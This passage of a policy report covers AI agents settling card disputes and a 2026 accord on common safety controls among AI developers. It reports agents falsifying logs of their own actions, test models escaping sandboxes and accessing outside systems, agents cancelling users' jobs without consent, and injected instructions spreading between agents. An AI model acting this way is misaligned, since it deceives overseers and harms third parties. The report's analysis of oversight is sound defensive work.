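| Permitted actions | Accept or contest claims about missing parcels |
| Limits | $200 per claim, $5,000 per day |
| Further delegation | One other agent, which may only read delivery records |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |

Without the daily limit, the agent could concede 1,000 false claims of $200 each and never exceed its authority. The rule on further delegation prevents a similar problem, provided that software checks that each new grant is no wider than the one it came from. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a framework of this kind, in which people can restrict what an agent may do and still trace who is accountable. A mandate can't show whether the agent is using its authority as the shop would wish. For example, the mandate remains valid even after the agent obeys instructions hidden in a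 customer's letter.

If the two companies have tested their agents together, the bank may want to confirm that the shop still runs the tested version. Cryptographic attestation can help with this. As the software loads, a security chip calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint, so a match shows that the shop loaded the same program. That program may still be a bad one, and the check usually doesn't cover a language model that the agent reaches over the internet.

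The agents then have to agree on what happened to the coat, and a shared message format isn't enough for that. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for 18 units of coffee on 03-07-2026, which the buyer's agent reads as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's as 18 crates on 3 July. With the coat, the shop's agent might report "delivered" because the carrier left the parcel in a locker, while the bank's agent takes that to mean the customer has it. The companies can define such words in advance. They can also have both agents restate the terms before committing, but this exposes the disagreement only if the restatement mentions the locker.

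Once the agents agree, the bank's payment system checks its own limits and sends the refund. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, during which either company can still object. Holding refunds for a day would give staff time to notice a mistake, but honest customers would wait a day longer.

Both companies will want a record that the other can't alter. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Each company signs its own entries and regularly sends the other its latest fingerprint, which prevents either from quietly rewriting the whole log. A signature commits a company to its account of events, but that account can be false from the start. METR found agents at OpenAI falsifying records of their own actions, so the entry for a refund should come from the payment system, not from the agent's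 description.

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

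Agents should check their authority at the moment they commit. Short expiry times help when other companies accept a mandate without checking whether it is still valid. The bank's agent makes a decision about every 38 seconds, so if the bank withdrew a mandate just after issuing it, the agent could make about 2,270 more decisions under a one-day mandate but only about 16 under a ten-minute one. The drawback of ten-minute mandates is that every agent stops within ten minutes if the renewal service fails.

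### Card-network rules

Suppose the refund was a mistake. The signatures and logs can show who agreed to what, but someone still has to decide who loses the $180. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have settled disputes like this one for decades, even though the bank and the shop have no contract with each other.

The card network has contracts with the customer's bank and the shop's bank, and the shop's bank passes the network's rules on to the shop in its own contract. The rules sort disputes into categories and set what evidence counts for each. They also set deadlines, and a side that misses one can lose by default. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides. It can fine a bank that breaks the rules, and a shop with too many disputes can lose the right to take cards.

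These rules work without anyone inspecting anyone else's software. The network can apply them using only a record of what each side submitted and when, and it has a penalty that every member fears. An agreement among companies that use agents could copy both features.

Card networks have begun to adapt to agents that shop. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Some customers of two banks can authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop, its bank and the customer's bank can recognise that an agent made the purchase. This helps if the customer later disputes the purchase, but it doesn't settle whether the agent bought what the customer wanted.

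### Protocols, mandates and trust frameworks

Suppliers sometimes present a communication protocol as if it made dealings between agents safe. It does only one of three separate jobs.

| Layer | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication protocol | How agents find each other and exchange tasks and messages | Agent2Agent (A2A) |
| Payment mandate | What a person or company authorised an agent to pay | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) |
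| Trust framework | Who may take part, whose credentials count and who pays for errors | Card-network rules |

Google released A2A in 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Two agents that use A2A can exchange messages about buying a $180 coat, but the protocol doesn't give either of them the right to spend the money. AP2, also from Google, adds signed mandates for payments. Companies that use these protocols still need a set of rules that binds them.

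Official standards for agents are still mostly proposals. In February 2026, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which still included basic questions such as how a company might identify its agents. The proposed project would adapt existing identity standards and trace each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

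By late October, the work had progressed to the second in a series of blog posts, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

The tokens that agents use are better covered. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines deal with how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The bank can already ask a supplier to follow them.

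The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, also has drafts on agents. Under one proposal, Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to websites so that each site can check who operates the agent. Almost anyone can submit an IETF draft, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. A supplier that advertises "IETF-compliant agent identity" based on a draft is therefore claiming too much.

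### Failures that no single company can prevent

Reid and colleagues match each kind of failure with the parties that can control it. The table applies some of these kinds of failure to card disputes.

| Setting | Failure | In card disputes | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | Hidden instructions spread between agents | A shop's reply tells the bank's agent to pay, and to repeat the message to other agents | An agent with no permissions rewrites incoming text first | The bank |
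| Federated | Agents settle into a pattern that suits their owners | Both sides' agents refuse doubtful claims because that ends cases sooner, and customers lose | Monitoring of refusal rates across all members | The network |
| Federated | Many agents react to one signal | A carrier's website fails, and every bank's agent refunds its parcels at once | Automatic pauses | The network |
| Open | One party poses as many | A fraudster's 50 agents vouch for one another | Credentials that tie each agent to a verified owner | Issuers, for agents that choose to join |
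| Open | A withdrawn credential still works | A shop's former agent goes on making deals | Short expiry times | Each issuer |

Some of these failures have already happened. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. Other researchers traced the network's more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Software can also raise prices without any messages between competitors. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors. Those algorithms were not language models, and much of the evidence about language models comes from simulations. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so there is little real experience to study.

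They see two reasonable choices for open environments. A company can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile stranger gains little, or it can deal only with agents that have joined voluntary identity and reputation schemes. Those schemes are immature, with no widely trusted body that issues credentials to agents in general and no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been withdrawn. The bank should choose tight restrictions for customers' agents, which can submit a complaint like anyone else but shouldn't be able to negotiate.

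### Chained errors and shared blind spots

Errors accumulate when several agents handle the same dispute. Suppose the shop's agent finds the delivery record, the bank's agent decides the claim, and another agent picks the transaction to refund. If each is right 99.5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 98.5%

of disputes. If any error spoils the result, 150 disputes in 10,000 go wrong, 150 times the bank's target. To meet the target, each agent could make at most about 1 error in 30,000. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 90,000 disputes without an error to show this for one agent, and it can't run that test on an agent that belongs to the shop.

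Adding a second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same wrongful refunds as the first. Suppose each checker misses 5% of wrongful refunds. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the refunds that the first missed, 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% get past both. Out of 10,000 wrongful refunds, that is 300 instead of 25.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the two refund checkers' misses were correlated that strongly, the second would miss about 78% of what the first missed. But the bank shouldn't assume the same correlation for its checkers, because forecasting is a different task and an event that surprises everyone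 throws off all the forecasts at once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were right were often outnumbered. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Buying the checker from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors match more closely when the models share a developer or underlying design. Errors also matched more closely between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

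Agents with the same information can also crowd onto the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice every time, whatever the number.

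The bank can measure the overlap between its own two checkers by giving both the same 1,000 refunds it knows are wrong. If the first misses 50 and the second misses 30 of those 50, the overlap is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A check that uses no language model, such as looking for an earlier refund in the ledger, is less likely to miss the same refunds.

### Safe agents in unsafe teams

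The checks so far assume that somebody sees the whole task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens when each agent sees only a part. They compared one agent with a team of nine running the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers that couldn't message one another. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals, and the results showed which one the agents gave up.

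With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, or 16 to 17 fewer in a test with 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A supplier therefore can't use a good result on one task to show that its agents are safe in teams.

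Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part, tested the finished program less often, and more often ignored a harm or left it to someone else. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

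All five models were Anthropic's, every agent had the same goals, and another AI model classified the agents' behaviour. The safety score also measures only caution, so a program that treated every patient would get full marks. A bank and a shop would struggle to copy the remedy, because neither will let the other's agent change its systems. They can at least agree on which company checks the whole settlement before money moves.

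*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the bank's situation by giving each agent a different user. In 77 scenarios across four settings, users competed for something limited and were served either by separate agents that could message one another or by a single coordinator. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
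|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts arriving in pieces | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's specific request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had read the message before paying in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. The bank could add the same rule to its payment system, blocking any refund while a message from the shop is unread.

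More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they relied on shared patient notes and couldn't message each other, compared with 70% when they could. Better instructions helped more, raising the clinic team's success rate to 95%, above its coordinator's. In the computing setting, some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

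No contracts or penalties bound the simulated users, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check the AI judges they used to assess consent and invented claims against human judgement. The coordinator could also see everyone's requests, and a bank and a shop in dispute would be unlikely to trust one agent to represent both. The study therefore measures the disadvantage of using separate agents but doesn't offer these two companies an alternative.

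### Who pays when both agents followed their rules

Suppose the shop's agent truthfully reports that nobody signed for the coat. The bank treats unsigned parcels as undelivered, so its agent grants the refund. The next day the customer collects the coat from the locker, and the shop loses $180 even though both agents followed their rules.

The shop probably can't undo the settlement by arguing that no employee approved it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. A company also can't easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

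Under the US act, if two parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that party can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. If both followed the procedure, this rule does not apply, and who bears the loss depends on the contracts between them.

Card networks show how a contract can settle in advance who bears a loss. Since October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in an American shop has generally fallen on whichever side, the shop's or the card issuer's, had not adopted chip technology. If both had adopted it, the bank that issued the card pays. Nobody has to prove carelessness, because the contract assigns the loss even when everyone complied.

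An agreement on agents could work the same way. A company that skipped a required step, such as checking that a mandate was still valid, would bear the loss. If neither company skipped a step, the shop could pay for errors that began with delivery records, because it chooses the carrier and can demand signatures. The bank could pay for errors in its agent's reasoning. The mistake over the coat could fit either category, since the record was accurate but incomplete, so the agreement also needs a default, such as an equal split. Reid and colleagues recommend naming in advance whose reading of the terms is final, because each company will otherwise insist that its own agent behaved correctly.

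If shops always paid, the bank would have little reason to improve its agent. A thousand wrongful refunds of $180 would cost shops $180,000 and the bank nothing. The agreement could therefore have both sides review a random sample of settlements and make the bank pay once its error rate exceeded the agreed target. Customers shouldn't have to wait for this, so the bank can settle with the customer first and resolve the dispute with the shop afterwards. Each company can then try to recover its share from its own supplier, as far as their contract allows.

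In an open environment there may be no such agreement, and the bank might not know whom to sue. Few companies would go to court over $180 anyway. The bank's agent can still accept evidence from a stranger's agent, but it should not make that agent any promises.

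## Common safety controls across competing AI developers

Banks and shops can agree on rules for dealings between their agents, but those rules don't bind the developers whose models the agents run on. If one developer spends two extra months checking that a model stays inside its test environment, the supplier of the bank's dispute agent may rent a rival's model that is ready sooner. The first developer then loses a customer, and the bank depends on a model from a less careful developer.

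A safeguard can still spread from one company to its rivals. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent free. Rivals could copy the design, buyers could ask for it, and from 1968 US law required seat belts in new cars. An AI developer can likewise publish a safeguard and show that it works. Customers, insurers and common standards can then push rivals to adopt it, and a law can require it of those that still refuse.

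### Why each developer waits for the others

Suppose a safeguard would cost each of two developers $20 million in delays. A developer without it expects to lose $15 million from accidents with its own models. Those accidents also cost its rival $15 million, because customers and politicians blame the whole industry. A developer that adopts the safeguard alone loses a further $10 million in sales to its rival. These illustrative figures give the following results for one developer.

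| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts it | Loses $20 million | Loses $45 million |
| Developer doesn't | Loses $5 million | Loses $30 million |

The developer is $15 million better off without the safeguard, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both go without it and lose $30 million each. If both had used it, each would have lost $20 million.

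A promise alone doesn't solve this, because each company still gains $15 million by breaking it. A penalty of more than $15 million would make adoption the better choice. If outsiders detected only one violation in three, the penalty would have to exceed $45 million. An agreement between rivals therefore depends on inspection as well as punishment.

A developer that protects its model from theft gets most of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to do this even without common rules. Common rules matter most when much of the harm falls on others, such as when a model breaks into another company's computers during a test.

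### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Several times in 2026, models under test reached systems outside their test environments, according to disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone disclosed four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI is part of SpaceX, so some lists of signatories name SpaceX instead. The pledge is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

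The accord sets out four layers of control but originally gave no dates. On 3 December, the six companies and the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and prevent unintended access to other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
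| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company acts | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If a model under test finds a route to the internet, the internal controls should block it. If an engineer has switched off an alarm, the checking team should notice. If that team reports to a manager whose bonus depends on an early launch, the auditor should object. The board committee can tell the chief executive to delay the launch. But all four layers could fail together if they rely on the same log and the model has falsified it, as METR found agents doing at OpenAI.

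The deadlines are also weaker than they look. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait two years for the first report. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

### What a common framework needs

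Companies need to agree on what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which one company might report as a single incident and another as 700. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on a different federal proposal, warned that no agreed methods existed for evaluating loss of control or the ability to help with biological weapons. It added that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

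Under the accord, the signatories meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could produce common definitions. But the minimum standards due in January are internal, so six companies could each set a different minimum and still meet the deadline.

The evidence also has to be comparable. Suppose two developers both report that no model escaped during testing, but one ran 300 tests and the other 30,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the escape rate is 1% for the first and 0.01% for the second. A bank choosing between the two models would see the same sentence in both reports. A common standard would specify how many tests to run, how hard testers should try to provoke an escape, and which version of the model to test.

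The strongest criticism of the accord, made by Desai in *Schellman CEO* (2026), is that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors. The criticism is still valid, because the accord would let a developer hire the consultants who designed its controls to judge whether those controls work.

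The accord's signatories could fill part of this gap by adopting existing conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, that do other significant business with the company, or whose pay depends on what they find. It also calls for each company to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's and having them publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The accord doesn't specify how much access an auditor should get, so even the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels might satisfy it.

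Developers also need to learn from each other's accidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is building a system that would let developers warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But warning the government doesn't automatically help rivals. If one company finds that models can escape through a software update service, the other five need to know within days, because their test environments may use the same service.

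The accord has no penalties for breaches. Trump called it "morally binding", and the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, but they haven't announced any consequences for ignoring the warning. Existing law might help a little, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception and could try the same with safety promises. However, wording as loose as "will aim to" would make a breach hard to prove.

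Smaller developers need a version of the common controls that they can afford. Even an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is 6% to 12% of revenue for a start-up with annual sales of $5 million, but less than 0.01% for a company with sales of $10 billion. Desai wants requirements to match the risk. A start-up that adapts an existing model to summarise contracts could rely mainly on the original developer's audit and test only what it changed. But a start-up whose model can break into computers should face the full requirements, whatever its size.

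Finally, the accord covers only companies that chose to sign it, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not. Microsoft has joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, but that doesn't bind it to the accord. The principles are ten British-led commitments to responsible development, which LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Chinese developers are also outside the accord, and several release models that anyone can download and modify, so no board committee can recall the downloaded copies.

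### The case for starting with promises

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary agreement. The accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI until December 2027. A voluntary trial can also show which controls work before legislators write them into law, and the accord acknowledges that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open.

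Carmakers have set a successful precedent for shared safety controls among competitors. In 2016, twenty of them promised American regulators and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that they would each make automatic emergency braking standard on 95% of their new cars by the 2022–23 production year. All twenty did so. Outsiders published every company's progress toward this target, so the public could see which companies were behind. The government followed with a stricter rule in 2024.

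The accord has dates but no equivalent number. Its signatories could publish how many audit findings each company has received and how many it has fixed, which would let customers compare the companies. Without something like this, a voluntary agreement can become a reason to delay legislation. The accord's supporters already disagree about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

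### Other routes to common controls

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices together. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* gives attack methods and potential attackers as examples of threats. Sharing this information helps because a trick that gets past one company's filters often works on another's, and a private warning lets rivals fix their models before criminals learn it.

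The Forum has also worked on some of the definitions the accord lacks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) records that it has proposed a taxonomy of tests for biological risks and three tiers for deciding who should see the results. In a report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes those that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. Either kind of assessment could satisfy the accord. But if a developer's tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, an assessor who only checked that staff had followed the procedure could miss it too.

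The Forum can't force a member to share anything, and companies outside it may not receive its warnings. Its role may soon grow, since *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will use the Forum to communicate with the accord's signatories.

Rivals can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed for the purpose. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were too willing to help with simulated misuse.

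A rival developer has the experts to test a model and a good reason to look for faults. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, or to go easy if it expects the same favour in return. In the same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models for breaking its terms of service, though it promised to keep allowing safety tests. Cross-testing therefore needs a contract that lets the tests continue when the companies fall out over other matters, and a third party that can repeat any result they dispute.

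Common controls could also come from the federal government. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers can give security agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

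Government testers could in principle compare every developer's models by the same methods. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping tests secret can protect national security, but competing developers can't adopt a standard they haven't seen, and a bank can't tell which tests a model has passed.

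Amodei wants Congress to replace much of this with law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside frontier companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only established companies can afford.

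The objection is strong against requirements with high fixed costs but weaker against those that affect only the most capable models. The waiting period would delay Anthropic as long as any other company at the frontier, and it wouldn't apply to a start-up with a weaker model. Congress could reduce the danger further by basing the threshold on what a model can do and having a public body set it. The proposal's larger weakness is that American law can't make a Chinese developer wait.

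### What competition law lets rivals agree

American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law is similar. Both generally allow rivals to cooperate on safety as long as each company makes its own decisions about prices, products and launch dates. Whether an agreement is legal depends on its details, so this table can only indicate where the risk lies.

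| Agreement between developers | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Use the same escape test and publish the results | Low, if any developer can use the test |
| Warn each other about a new attack | Low, if warnings leave out prices, customers and launch plans |
| Accept only auditors who meet a published standard | Moderate; the standard must concern competence and be open to newcomers |
| Release no new models until March | High, because it limits what customers can buy |
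| Add no safeguards beyond the agreed minimum | High, because it stops companies from competing on safety |

A good motive doesn't make an anticompetitive agreement legal. American engineers agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had chosen competition and a profession couldn't overrule that choice. Courts might also reject a safety argument from developers that agreed among themselves to Amodei's waiting period, which is a good reason to ask Congress for the waiting period instead.

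Companies can also misuse standards to keep rivals out. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel pipe makers weren't immune from a competition lawsuit. AI companies that wrote an audit standard only they could afford would risk a similar suit.

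A common minimum standard can also become a maximum. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The signatories' minimum standards should therefore leave each company free to exceed them and to advertise that it does.

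The White House's involvement doesn't protect the six companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. That ruling matters here because the task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The American financial industry has such a body, which can fine or expel brokers, but it works under a statute and a federal regulator reviews its rules. An AI body that fined its members or shut out a developer would be much safer legally with similar backing from Congress. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

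### How nuclear operators check each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. INPO sends a team, which includes staff from other operators, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work and grades the plant. INPO keeps its detailed findings confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

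The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same years and operators earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

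Peer pressure also had limits. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its managers didn't correct the problems. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the top executives left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, operators cared about one another's plants because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

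INPO reviews and NRC inspections together still missed corrosion that grew for years at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

### How airlines share near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

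Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA gave NASA this job because pilots wouldn't confess to an agency that could punish them. In 2007, airlines and the FAA began to pool flight-recorder data and crew reports through MITRE, a non-profit organisation. Airlines receive industry-wide results without seeing individual rivals' records, and the rules bar using the data for punishment.

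In 1998, a team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA set out to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in ten years, and it reported a fall of 83%. The exact figure is uncertain because fatal crashes are so rare, and better equipment contributed to the fall, but the improvement lasted.

Data don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners there over about three years, including 85 at very short range.

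The task force's planned reporting system would send warnings to officials who have also threatened companies that respond badly, so a developer may hesitate to report an escape that hurt nobody. A neutral body could collect these near misses, as NASA does for pilots who might hesitate to report to the FAA, their regulator. It could remove the company's name and send the technical details to every developer within days. Companies should not get this protection for deliberate violations or for hiding harm to others.

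AI developers lack several conditions that helped the older systems.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Airlines | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to care about rivals' safety | One accident could threaten every plant | A crash can frighten passengers away from flying | A rival's accident hurts the industry's reputation but may also bring in customers |
| Competition | Most had separate territories when INPO began | Compete on fares and routes, seldom on safety | Race to release more capable models, which safeguards can delay |
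| Regulator behind the scheme | The NRC can shut a plant | The FAA can ground an airline | No federal agency has a clear legal power to stop an unsafe model |
| Common measurements | Unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses | Flight-recorder data | No agreed measure of escapes or dangerous abilities |
| Pace of change | Reactors run for decades | Aircraft types fly for decades | New models arrive every few months |

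The six signatories could create common measurements without waiting for Congress, starting with an agreement on what counts as an escape. They could also pay a neutral body to collect reports, but they can't set up a regulator themselves. Managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored their peers until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. A developer that ignored its auditor today would face no comparable consequence.
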